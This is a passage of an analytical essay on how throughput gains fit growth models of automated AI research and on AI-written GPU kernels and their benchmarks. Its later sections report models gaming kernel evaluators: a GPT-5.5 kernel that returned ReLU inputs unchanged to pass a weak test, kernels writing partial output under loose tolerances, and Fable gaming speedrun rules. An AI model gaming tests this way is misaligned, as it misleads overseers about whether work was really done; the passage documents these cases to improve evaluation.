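If C is fixed, growth accelerates when the exponent on A is above 1, that is, when λ > β. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* states the same condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. The table uses λ = 0.5 for illustration.

| β | r | Labor needed for steady growth when A doubles | Growth rate after ten doublings of A |
|---|---|---|---|
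| 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.74× | twice the initial rate |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2× | unchanged |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 2.30× | half the initial rate |

Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce. That is more than enough in the first row and too little in the last.

In this equation, A reaches infinity at a finite date when r is above 1. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He also points out that the equation describes an "efficiency explosion", since the AI researchers become cheaper to run but no more intelligent.

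A throughput gain counts in full in models of AI research. Tom Davidson of Forethought suggests thinking of software as having doubled when a developer can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same compute. An inference kernel that doubles the speed of generating text therefore counts as a doubling of software, although its compute-equivalent gain is 1×.

### One number for three uses of compute

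AI developers use compute to run AI researchers, to run experiments and to train their largest models. Jones's equation with L = C × A covers only the first use. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead applies A to training, making an AI system's capability depend on A × C, and treats experimental compute as the only input to research.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) distinguishes the two meanings of A. If A measures inference efficiency, doubling it doubles the number of AI researchers. If A measures training efficiency, doubling it lets the developer train a more capable system with the same compute, but doesn't directly provide more copies of that system.

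A model with a single A assumes that every improvement multiplies effective compute by the same factor in all the uses A covers, whatever the size of the run. Throughput gains can break this assumption because some apply only to certain uses or run sizes. For example, a kernel for the backward pass doesn't speed up inference, and an experiment on eight chips gains nothing from a parallelism method for 10,000.

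### Combining compute and labor

Jones's equation has no separate term for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace L with a combination of research compute K and labor L:

F(K, L) = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits research no matter how much there is of the other. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

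With physical compute fixed and AI doing the research, the condition for explosive growth depends on σ:

| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ = 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

The condition in the last row would require ideas to get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

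To estimate σ, they collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies respond by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. The regression gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

The result reversed when they changed the definition of the compute input. Larger frontier models may require larger experiments, so the alternative version replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can afford:

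E = x × research compute ÷ training compute of the frontier model

The constant x allows for learning from experiments smaller than the frontier model. This version gave σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

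The data aren't sufficient to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported ratio of research to training spending, 1:3 at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout their data. They acknowledge that the estimate based on these experiments could therefore be badly wrong.

### Better software also means more experiments

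Davidson had already objected to treating compute as a fixed input. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he argues that research needs experiments, and that more efficient algorithms let a developer run more of them on the same chips. Software progress then increases both inputs. If A multiplies them equally,

F(A × K, A × L) = A × F(K, L)

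The pace of progress is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so the condition for explosive growth is λ > β for every value of σ, including values below 1, where a bottleneck had seemed to rule out an explosion.

Whitfill agreed with this objection when it came up in discussion of the paper. He added that it assumes the same algorithmic progress improves both inference and research compute, an assumption he found reasonable. The objection also implied that the first estimate of σ had understated how quickly experiments were getting cheaper. When he reran the regression assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months, he got σ = 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10. Compute and labor now looked like weak complements instead of strong substitutes, although 1, the boundary between the two, is only about one standard error away.

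The correction still leaves out throughput. The original price series counts the FLOP a rented GPU can perform in an hour, and the eight-month doubling time comes from research that also counts FLOP. Neither includes changes in how much of the GPU's speed an experiment uses.

Davidson also anticipated the argument that only near-frontier experiments matter, and he gives two replies. First, researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a company's compute. Second, algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI compute. This steady progress is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, because at that elasticity extra researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments.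 It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.5 or 0.8, since the number of researchers also rose steeply.

Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to σ between 0.83 and 1. The revised estimate of 0.89 falls within that range.

### Adding a throughput factor

Let u be the factor by which a throughput gain raises the useful work per chip. Suppose it applies equally to experiments and to AI researchers. Research effort then becomes

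F(u × K, u × L) = u × F(K, L)

The pace of progress rises by a factor of u^λ. With u = 1.5 and λ = 0.5, research goes 1.22 times as fast. The elasticity σ doesn't affect this result because both inputs have grown in the same proportion.

This result holds only if the gain is the same for both inputs, doubling both inputs doubles research effort, and human labor is negligible. A faster kernel doesn't speed up human researchers, so if they supplied half of the labor, with σ = 1 and equal weights on compute and labor, the same 1.5× gain would speed up research by 1.17×. If they supplied nearly all of the labor, the speedup would be 1.11×, all of it from faster experiments.

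The elasticity matters when a gain helps only one input. Speculative decoding speeds up AI researchers but not training experiments, while a faster backward pass speeds up training experiments but not AI researchers. The table describes a point late in the automation of research, when AI labor and experiments started out equal but AI labor has since grown 100-fold relative to experiments. It again uses equal weights, u = 1.5 and λ = 0.5.

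| What the throughput gain speeds up | Pace if σ = 2.58 | Pace if σ = 0.89 | Pace if σ is near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments and AI researchers | 1.22× | 1.22× | 1.22× |
| Experiments only | 1.01× | 1.14× | 1.22× |
| AI researchers only | 1.21× | 1.08× | 1.00× |

If labor and compute are complements, faster training is worth more than faster inference at this stage, because experiments are scarce and researchers are plentiful. If labor is a good substitute for compute, faster inference is worth more.

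Faster experiments also raise the limit on what extra labor can achieve. In Davidson's version of the formula, which has equal weights and leaves out λ, unlimited labor with fixed compute could speed up software progress by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2, the limit is 32 times today's pace. Making every experiment 1.5 times as fast raises the limit to 48 times today's pace.

### When only near-frontier experiments count

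The result changes if research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments and the developer also uses the throughput gain to train a larger frontier model. The factor u then appears in both parts of the ratio:

E = x × (u × research compute) ÷ (u × training compute) = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The gain cancels out, and Whitfill and Wu make the same point about algorithmic advances in general. The correction that lowered a different estimate from 2.58 to 0.89 did not affect their estimate for this version.

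Whitfill suggests that a developer could get around this by not training a larger frontier model, even when it can. Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips for training and divides them as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024, with 2,500 for research and 7,500 for the frontier run. The table measures capacity in chips at the old throughput and sets x to 1. The last column assumes that σ is near zero, experiments remain the scarcer input, and λ = 0.5.

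| After a 1.5× throughput gain | Research capacity | Frontier run | Near-frontier experiments | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain, for comparison | 2,500 | 7,500 | 0.33 | 1.00× |
| The frontier run grows by 1.5× | 3,750 | 11,250 | 0.33 | 1.00× |
| The frontier stays the same | 3,750 | 7,500 | 0.50 | 1.22× |
| The same, with the freed chips moved to research | 7,500 | 7,500 | 1.00 | 1.73× |

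In the last case, the frontier run needs only 5,000 chips to finish on time. The 2,500 chips this frees double the number available for research, and each research chip does 1.5 times as much work.

With a growing frontier, the gain produces a better model, which may be a better researcher. The equation omits this effect, so its result of 1.00× is probably too low. If σ were 0.89 instead of near zero, the extra AI researchers would also help, by about 1.08× under the previous table's assumptions.

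Developers in close competition may be unwilling to freeze the size of their models for long. But they could do so for several months between major training runs, which might be enough to matter if AI had already made research much faster.

### A higher level without lasting growth

A throughput gain on fixed chips has a ceiling, because utilization cannot exceed 100%. To see what a bounded gain does over time, let A = u × a, where a is the rest of software efficiency, and suppose that ideas get harder to find as a rises. With AI doing all the research,

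growth rate of a = δ × (C × u)^λ × a^(λ−β)

The throughput factor multiplies the growth rate, but it doesn't appear in the exponent λ − β, which determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. It therefore can't turn slowing growth into accelerating growth.

For example, suppose *a* would initially grow at a continuous rate of 100% a year, equivalent to 2.7-fold annual growth. A single 1.5× throughput gain at the start raises this rate to 122%. The table shows what happens next.

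| | Without the gain | With the gain |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1.25: time until a becomes infinite | 10 years | 8.2 years |
| r = 0.83: growth of a in the first ten years | 1,020× | 2,970× |
| r = 0.83: continuous growth rate after ten years | 50% | 55% |

In the accelerating case, everything happens 18% sooner with the gain. In the slowing case, a is about 2.9 times as high after ten years as it would be without the gain, and this ratio eventually approaches 7.6. Over those ten years, the difference in growth rates shrinks from 22% to 10%. The two growth rates converge unless engineers keep finding further throughput gains, which they can't do forever because there is a ceiling.

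A developer that starts at 40% utilization can raise throughput by at most 2.5×, which would speed up research by 1.58× if λ = 0.5. Inference often has more room for improvement, but its throughput gains are bounded too.

Ord's analysis gives another reason why throughput gains can't produce unlimited acceleration. AI systems improve one another in steps, and each step takes time, which he calls the generation time. He proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough for infinitely many steps to fit into a finite period. If the generation time has a minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity by any date.

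Raising throughput is one way to shorten a generation. A 1.5× gain could cut a 90-day training run at 40% utilization to 60 days. The same operations on the same chips would take at least 36 days, even at 100% utilization. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up while generations get shorter, settle into a fast but steady exponential once they stop getting shorter, and then plateau. Throughput gains would contribute mainly to the first period.

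### A model with its own ceiling

*GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, treats throughput differently, multiplying the whole stock of usable physical compute by software efficiency S, measured in effective FLOP per FLOP. A planner then divides this effective compute between training, which determines which tasks AI can do, and inference, which determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them.

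For its starting figures, *GATE* assumes that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, which is roughly the chip's peak speed sustained all year. Physical compute is therefore what the chips could do at full utilization, so any throughput gain has to count as an increase in S. But the studies *GATE* cites to show how fast software improves count only training FLOP, so its evidence for the growth of S leaves out throughput gains.

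In *GATE*, a 1.5× throughput gain would multiply the number of digital workers on automated tasks by 1.5 if the division of compute stayed the same. It would have less effect on which tasks AI can do, because the automated share rises with the logarithm of effective compute. If full automation takes a million times the effective compute at which automation begins, a frontier model with 1.5 times the effective compute can do another 3% of the tasks that AI could not do at the start.

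The gain has no direct effect on software research. In *GATE*, S grows according to a version of Jones's equation in which the research input is money:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × (investment in software research)^λ

Here θ is the productivity of that investment, and φ corresponds to β. Chip speed doesn't appear in this equation. Faster chips speed up research only if automation makes the economy richer and the planner invests more. The factor u^λ from the earlier models is therefore absent in the short run.

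*GATE* also has a maximum software efficiency, S_max. It multiplies the growth rate by the share of the possible improvement that remains, measured in logarithms:

(log S_max − log S) ÷ (log S_max − log S at the start)

Throughput may have a much lower ceiling than software as a whole, which a model with a single software ceiling would not represent. If that single ceiling, S_max, were 10,000 times the starting level, a 1.5× throughput gain would use up 4% of the room for growth on a log scale and slow later growth by 4%. If throughput had its own ceiling of 2.5×, the same gain would use up 44% of the room for throughput growth. A model could represent both limits by giving throughput and learning efficiency separate growth equations, each with its own ceiling.

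*GATE* lists as a limitation that its single measure of software doesn't capture how improvements vary with the scale of computation.

### When the gain differs between runs

Let u_small be the throughput gain in research experiments and u_frontier the gain in the largest training run. If the developer uses the whole u_frontier gain to enlarge that run, the number of near-frontier experiments is multiplied by u_small/u_frontier. The number stays the same only if the two gains are equal.

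The table applies this to two gains described earlier. One is an attention kernel three times as fast, used in narrow and wide models with a context of 8,192 tokens. The other is the advantage of combined parallelism over sharded data parallelism alone, with experiments on eight GPUs and a frontier run on 1,536. The last column again assumes that σ is near zero, that experiments are the scarcer input, and that λ = 0.5.

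| Throughput gain | u_small | u_frontier | Near-frontier experiments | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all runs | 1.5× | 1.5× | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| Faster attention kernel | 1.74× | 1.07× | 1.63× | 1.28× |
| Combined parallelism | 1× | 3.2× | 0.31× | 0.56× |

A kernel that mostly helps small models speeds up research even when the frontier keeps growing. A method that helps only the largest run slows research down if the developer uses the gain to train a larger model, because the gap widens between the frontier model and the models researchers have enough compute to test. If the developer instead kept the frontier model the same size and gave the freed chips to researchers, the same method would speed research up.

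If the pace of research depends on the total number of experiments, regardless of their size, then u_frontier has no direct effect on it. In that case, a growth model with a single multiplier would overstate the value of combined parallelism by a factor of 1.8 (the square root of 3.2) if it took that multiplier from the frontier run. If it took the multiplier from small experiments, it would leave out the benefit of combined parallelism for the final product.

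Whether throughput improves in training or in inference also matters. Whitfill considered a case where experiments and AI labor have separate software efficiencies. He found that when σ is below 1, the input whose efficiency grows more slowly holds back the other. Rapid gains in inference throughput would therefore help little unless experiments also came to need less compute. Epoch AI similarly warns that its own equation would overstate the chance of a software explosion if software progress did little to reduce the compute that experiments need.

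Some kinds of scale-dependence would stop mattering in a software-only explosion. The developer would have no more chips than before, so parallelism methods that become more valuable as clusters grow would have no larger clusters to run on. The typical experiment might even get smaller, because if the number of AI researchers grew 1,000-fold, each would have a thousandth of the previous share of chips. Research would then benefit most from throughput gains that reduce fixed overhead in very small runs.

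### Separate conditions for efficiency and capability

The models so far assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible for AI research and divides the work into many tasks, only some of which AI can do. In this model, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is its output on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

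Suppose efficiency grows as A^η, while the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as A^(−μ). Let τ be the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli takes to be below 1. With fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers, an explosion requires both

efficiency returns = λ × η/β > 1

and

capability returns = λ × μ/((1 − τ) × β) > 1

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still have to do become a bottleneck, while improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labor over more and more tasks.

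In this model, a throughput gain multiplies the supply of AI labor by u, but it changes neither condition because it affects none of the exponents. How much it speeds up research at a given moment depends on how far automation has gone. The table uses Tadepalli's baseline of τ = 0.61 and assumes the available AI labor, measured in human equivalents, is ten times the human workforce.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Increase in research output from u = 1.5 | Increase in pace with λ = 0.5 |
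|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 3% |
| 90% | 43% | 20% |

Throughput gains add little to research output until AI can do most of the tasks. With half of the tasks automated, even unlimited AI labor could raise output to only 5.9 times what the humans would produce alone.

Tadepalli estimates the two returns from historical growth rates. For efficiency, he divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of the research workforce, which gives 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. (These are continuous rates, equivalent to growth of about 2.5× and 2.4× a year.) He estimates capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

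Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it only reflects how uncertain the inputs are. Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Explosions occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

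Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of them would prevent an explosion or whether faster training would ease that shortage.

### Which efficiency estimates include throughput

Tadepalli's growth rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. The table also lists the efficiency returns that each estimate would give on its own.

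| Source of the estimate | Growth rate per year | Weight | Efficiency returns | Includes throughput? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open-weight models at a fixed score, adjusted for hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 | Yes |
| FLOP to train language models to a fixed loss | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 | No |
| FLOP to train image-recognition models to a fixed accuracy | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 | No |
| The scale-invariant part of the gain in language models | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 | No |

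The price-based estimate is the only one that measures inference, which is what the model requires, and the only one that can reflect a faster inference kernel or better batching. But it is based on a few models over a short period, April 2024 to November 2025, and prices can also change for commercial reasons.

Including throughput makes the estimate more accurate about the past but may make it less useful for forecasting. If part of the fall in prices came from throughput gains that have a ceiling, that part can't continue indefinitely on fixed chips. Its size is unknown, but even a small part would matter. Byrnes guessed 1.14× a year for training small models, a continuous rate of 0.13. Subtracting this from the price-based estimate lowers the average from 0.92 to about 0.85, and the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.99.

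The difference is tiny compared with the interval of 0.45 to 2.52, but the central estimate is so close to the threshold that what "efficiency" includes still matters. Whether learning gains are constant or depend on scale matters far more. If compute is fixed and only the scale-invariant part of past progress can continue, the efficiency returns fall to 0.10, and an explosion is impossible in this model.

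Other published estimates of r mix the two kinds of gain in different ways. Epoch AI's figure of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, comes from the chess program Stockfish. The estimate converts each improvement in playing strength into an equivalent amount of extra computation time, so code that merely runs faster presumably counts as progress. Epoch AI considers the Stockfish data its best. Its estimates for image recognition and reinforcement learning have medians above 1, but they measure training efficiency and the amount of experience a system needs, neither of which determines how many AI researchers a developer can run.

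## What it costs to find throughput gains, and how far AI can find them

Some kinds of software progress take more time and hardware to find than others, a difference that growth models with a single software multiplier leave out. An engineer can check a new kernel's output and time it on one chip within minutes. Testing a new optimizer takes whole training runs, usually at several model sizes. Testing a parallelism method may take thousands of chips, though only for a few training steps.

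How much a gain costs to find is a separate matter from whether it holds at every scale:

| Change | Gain across scales | Test it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster attention kernel | Depends on context length and model width | Minutes on one chip |
| Combined parallelism | Grows with the cluster | A few steps on a large cluster |
| Muon instead of AdamW | Roughly constant, if developers retune it | Training runs at several sizes |
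| Mixture-of-experts | Probably grows with compute | Training runs at several sizes |

Engineers can time the attention kernel for each run, but researchers still disagree about the Muon optimizer's advantage after testing it in many training runs.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute such tests have used. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper and noted the combined peak speed of the hardware. The total for the Transformer paper, for example, is 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight GPUs.

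Barnett marks 13 of the 36 as mathematically equivalent to an older method, meaning they compute the same result more efficiently. The 13 include FlashAttention, activation recomputation and all nine parallelism methods on the list. This category roughly matches pure throughput gains, although some of its methods mainly save memory. The figures below are calculated from his list.

| | 13 equivalent methods | 23 other innovations |
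|---|---|---|
| Median compute in the original experiments | negligible | 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Number that used at most 10²¹ FLOP | 11 | 7 |
| Median peak speed of the hardware, where reported | 16,000 trillion FLOP/s | 1,100 trillion FLOP/s |

One H100 at 40% utilization takes about 3,900 hours to perform 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is enough time for about 230,000 one-minute kernel tests.

Even the equivalent methods that used a lot of compute may not have needed it. FlashAttention's experiments took 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 15 times as much as the Transformer's, because Dao and colleagues trained whole models to show that the kernel was useful. Showing that it was correct and fast would have taken far less. Low-precision methods do need training runs, since only training shows whether the rounding does harm. The experiments for one 8-bit training method on the list took 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about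 170 times as much as FlashAttention's.

The last row of the table reverses the pattern. Seven of the nine parallelism methods used more hardware than eight H100s, compared with one of the ten non-equivalent innovations whose hardware Barnett could establish. The 13 whose hardware he could not establish include most of the expensive ones, so the median of 1,100 is probably too low. The largest figure, 479,000 trillion FLOP/s, is for Narayanan and colleagues' combined parallelism. It seems to be an underestimate, because the 3,072 A100s in their largest test have a combined peak twice as high.

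Barnett studied whether legal limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress. He found that about half of the innovations he examined would have fit under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. The first cap, on total operations, would mostly block research on learning efficiency, while the second, on hardware, would mostly block research on parallelism. An AI company with a large cluster and far more AI researchers than it can supply with experiments would be much like a developer under the first cap. It would have few operations per researcher but a large machine for brief tests, which favors the search for throughput gains.

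These estimates leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and all work by closed developers. The omissions probably matter more for learning efficiency than for throughput, because a failed kernel wastes minutes while a failed training recipe can waste weeks. The compute used in experiments has also grown about 2.5× a year, excluding innovations that took a negligible amount, and Barnett projects a median of 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028 if that continues. He adds that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, so they would need less than past experiments used.

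### Tests that need the whole cluster

A ten-minute test on 3,072 GPUs uses 512 GPU-hours, which is small for a training experiment, but nothing else can run on those chips during the test. A developer that set aside 1% of such a cluster's time could run about ten of these tests a week, no matter how many AI engineers had ideas to test.

The MegaScale results suggest that a small cluster with an even smaller batch can reproduce some of the communication problems of a large one. A simulator could test many more layouts, but its predictions would first have to match measured step times on real clusters. The hardest effects to reproduce are long network delays and rare failures, which seldom appear on a small test cluster. Extra labor therefore replaces compute less easily in parallelism work than in kernel writing.

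### AlphaEvolve's 23% and 1%

When candidate programs can be scored automatically and with little effort, software can run the search for better ones. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. An engineer supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator that scores each program. Language models then propose changes to programs from a database. The system compiles and scores each new version and returns only the best correct ones to the database, while keeping some variety so that the search doesn't settle too early on one design. According to the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), AlphaEvolve has been used on data center scheduling, chip design and compiler output as well as kernels.

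Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication kernel used to train its Gemini models 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, these figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of training time, because a 23% speedup cuts the kernel's running time by 19%, or roughly 1% of the total. In that case, no speedup of this kernel could have cut total training time by more than about 5%.

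Saving 1% is still worthwhile on a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the evaluator needs only short timing tests to find it.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

KernelBench (2025), the most widely used test of AI-written kernels, has 250 problems in three levels: single operations, short sequences of operations and whole models. In each problem, the model has to write a replacement for working PyTorch code. According to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026), the best models of early 2025 beat PyTorch on their first attempt on 12% of the problems at the first level, 36% at the second and 12% at the third. Ten rounds of feedback raised DeepSeek-R1's score at the second level from 36% to 72%.

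METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, removed flawed problems from the benchmark that year and gave models better tools. Its agents achieved an average speedup of 1.81×, according to *AI Agents Speed Up GPU Kernels 1.81x with Scaffolding*. But METR's researchers judged that the agents' kernels were never as novel or sophisticated as the best open-source ones, and the agents could not adapt FlashAttention-2.

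Models have improved a great deal since. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 write kernels for 56 single-operation problems from KernelBench and compared the kernels with the fastest of three PyTorch baselines. GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91% of the problems and beat the baseline on 22 of them, with a median speedup of 1.24× on those. The best open-weight model they tried, with 32 billion parameters, wrote correct kernels for 30% and beat the baseline on three.

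A harder successor, KernelBench-Mega, rewards fusing a model's whole forward pass into one "megakernel". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports these speedups over an optimized PyTorch baseline on a Blackwell workstation card:

| Model | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 18.7× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.4× |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.3× |

Fable's program launches one kernel per generated token, while the other high-scoring programs launch 4 to 14. These speedups are for generating text one token at a time, where utilization starts out very low. In training, each launch processes thousands of tokens, so the fixed overhead of launching matters far less and speedups anywhere near 18.7× are not available.

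In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This 1.8× ratio compares the human time needed with each model. It doesn't measure the script's speedup or the time saved compared with working without AI.

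*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reports that public models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. Models did much worse on some tasks that depend on judgment. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Making code faster is an optimization task with an automatic score, so it is the kind of task models do well.

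### Kernels that skip the work

Automatic scores can be misleading when the evaluator is flawed, and kernel evaluators have had serious flaws. The standard KernelBench test compares kernels with PyTorch running in full 32-bit arithmetic. Since the A100, Nvidia's chips have had a mode called TF32, which runs 32-bit matrix multiplications on the fast matrix units at slightly lower precision. A generated kernel that only turns on TF32 looks like a large improvement, though an engineer could do the same with one line of code.

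*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned on TF32 in the PyTorch baseline and added hidden correctness tests. The average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, so its correct kernels were slower on average than PyTorch. Most of the drop came from the baseline change, especially on sequences of operations, where the fairer baseline alone lowered the average speedup from 1.67× to 0.88×.

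The hidden tests caught kernels that did not perform the required computation. One problem asks for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The standard test uses only inputs between 0 and 1, which ReLU does not change. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the test input's shape and returned the input unchanged. It passed, with a recorded speedup of 374×. Zhang and colleagues corrected this by also running each kernel on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 makes the inputs negative, so a kernel that returns them unchanged fails.

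Agarwal and colleagues found a different flaw in KernelBench, which accepts an output if every number is within a fixed distance of the right answer (0.01 in 16-bit tests). In one softmax problem, each row has 393,216 entries that add up to 1, so a typical entry is about 0.0000025 and an output of all zeros passes. One kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and was scored as a 283× speedup. The researchers investigated because no memory-bound operation could speed up that much.

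The team took longer to catch another faulty kernel, which scored a more plausible 1.74×. For two days they believed it was their best result. It applied softmax to chunks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. The team now measures error relative to the size of the correct answer, checks how much of the output a kernel wrote, and tests known properties such as the sum of each row. Any one of these checks would have caught both kernels.

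Kernels are also hard to time accurately. GPU work runs in the background while the main program continues, so a badly written timer may stop before the chip has finished and make a kernel look faster than it is. Timing errors can also hide real speedups. Agarwal and colleagues once withdrew a genuine speedup because their timing loop paused between trials, which let the GPU's clock slow down. They also found that single measurements tended to overstate the speed of new kernels, and three claimed speedups disappeared when they timed them again.

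Even a correct, accurately timed kernel may not be fast in real use. Zhang and colleagues allow kernels to specialize in one input shape, which is legitimate if that shape matches real use. But *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) finds that KernelBench and several of its successors do not draw their problems from production workloads, and a kernel that is fast on a benchmark's shapes can be slow on others. Benchmarks can also overlook memory use. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% used more memory than PyTorch did, which could force a developer to use smaller batches.

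The average of 0.88× understates what a developer would gain, because it includes every slow kernel, and a developer would keep the library's version wherever it is faster. GPT-5.5 still beat the fairer baseline on 52% of single operations and 65% of sequences, from five attempts with no feedback.

### How much of a real model AI-written kernels reach

Agarwal and colleagues also profiled the running time of complete models on A100s. They labeled matrix multiplication and FlashAttention "already optimal" and counted normalization, softmax and similar simple operations as improvable by generated kernels.

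| Workload | Share of time open to generated kernels | Speedup if that work took no time |
|---|---|---|
| Running a 70-billion-parameter language model | 8.9% | 1.10× |
| Running a 14-billion-parameter language model | 16.8% | 1.20× |
| Training the same 14-billion-parameter model | 16.1% | 1.19× |
| Training a recommender system | 41.9% | 1.72× |

GPT-5.6 did not reduce that work to zero. Suppose it improves 22 of every 56 operations by the median of 1.24×, and that those operations take up a typical share of the time. The language models in the table would then save 0.7% to 1.3% of their total time. (The paper's own table gives 1.3% to 2.5%, but those figures match the higher success rate and speedup that the team measured on recommender kernels. Its abstract says roughly 1%.)

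The share is smaller in the larger language model because its matrix multiplications take up more of the time. A kernel of this kind would therefore speed up small experiments more than frontier runs, just as a faster attention kernel does at a fixed context length.

The estimate is too low, though, because it treats some operations as "already optimal". The AI-written matrix multiplication kernels in *CUDA-L2* beat Nvidia's tuned library by 11.4% on the same type of chip. The "already optimal" operations take up 64% of the 14-billion-parameter model's training time, so making all of them 11.4% faster would speed up training by 1.07×, several times the gain from the simple operations. AI engineers have more to gain from slightly speeding up the most time-consuming operations than from greatly speeding up small ones, but human experts have already put the most work into the time-consuming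 ones.

The optimizer's update took a further 18% of training time. It has to move 88 GB between memory and the processors, which would take about 59 milliseconds at the bandwidth the team expected. The measured time was 56 milliseconds, so no kernel that moves the same data can be much faster. A larger batch would spread this time over more tokens, but the profile covers only one batch size.

### Labor in place of compute

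In kernel writing, labor can replace experimental compute almost completely. An engineer, human or AI, needs only one chip and a few minutes to test an idea, so a shortage of near-frontier experiments hardly matters. In the growth models' terms, the elasticity σ is high for this kind of work even if it is low for AI research as a whole. AI labor needs compute to run, but it can make progress here without large training runs.

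Public speed contests show how searching for learning-efficiency gains differs from searching for throughput gains. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents look for ways to train the 124-million-parameter speedrun model in fewer steps. The agents started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, when the latest claimed record was 2,600. An entry using GPT-5.5, which ranked 18th, reached 3,234 steps after 1.1 days, a reduction of 1.7%. Testing each idea required training the model, and a gain at this size may not hold at a larger one.

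Random variation between runs increases the compute needed to find gains. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest to train a small image classifier, in which the organizers ran each solution 200 times to score it. That many runs is practical for a tiny model but not for a large one. Fable's best entry combined learning changes with throughput work, such as fusing the optimizer's operations, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 mostly shortened the training schedule. As the title suggests, Fable also excelled at gaming the rules, so even tests that use little compute need careful checking.

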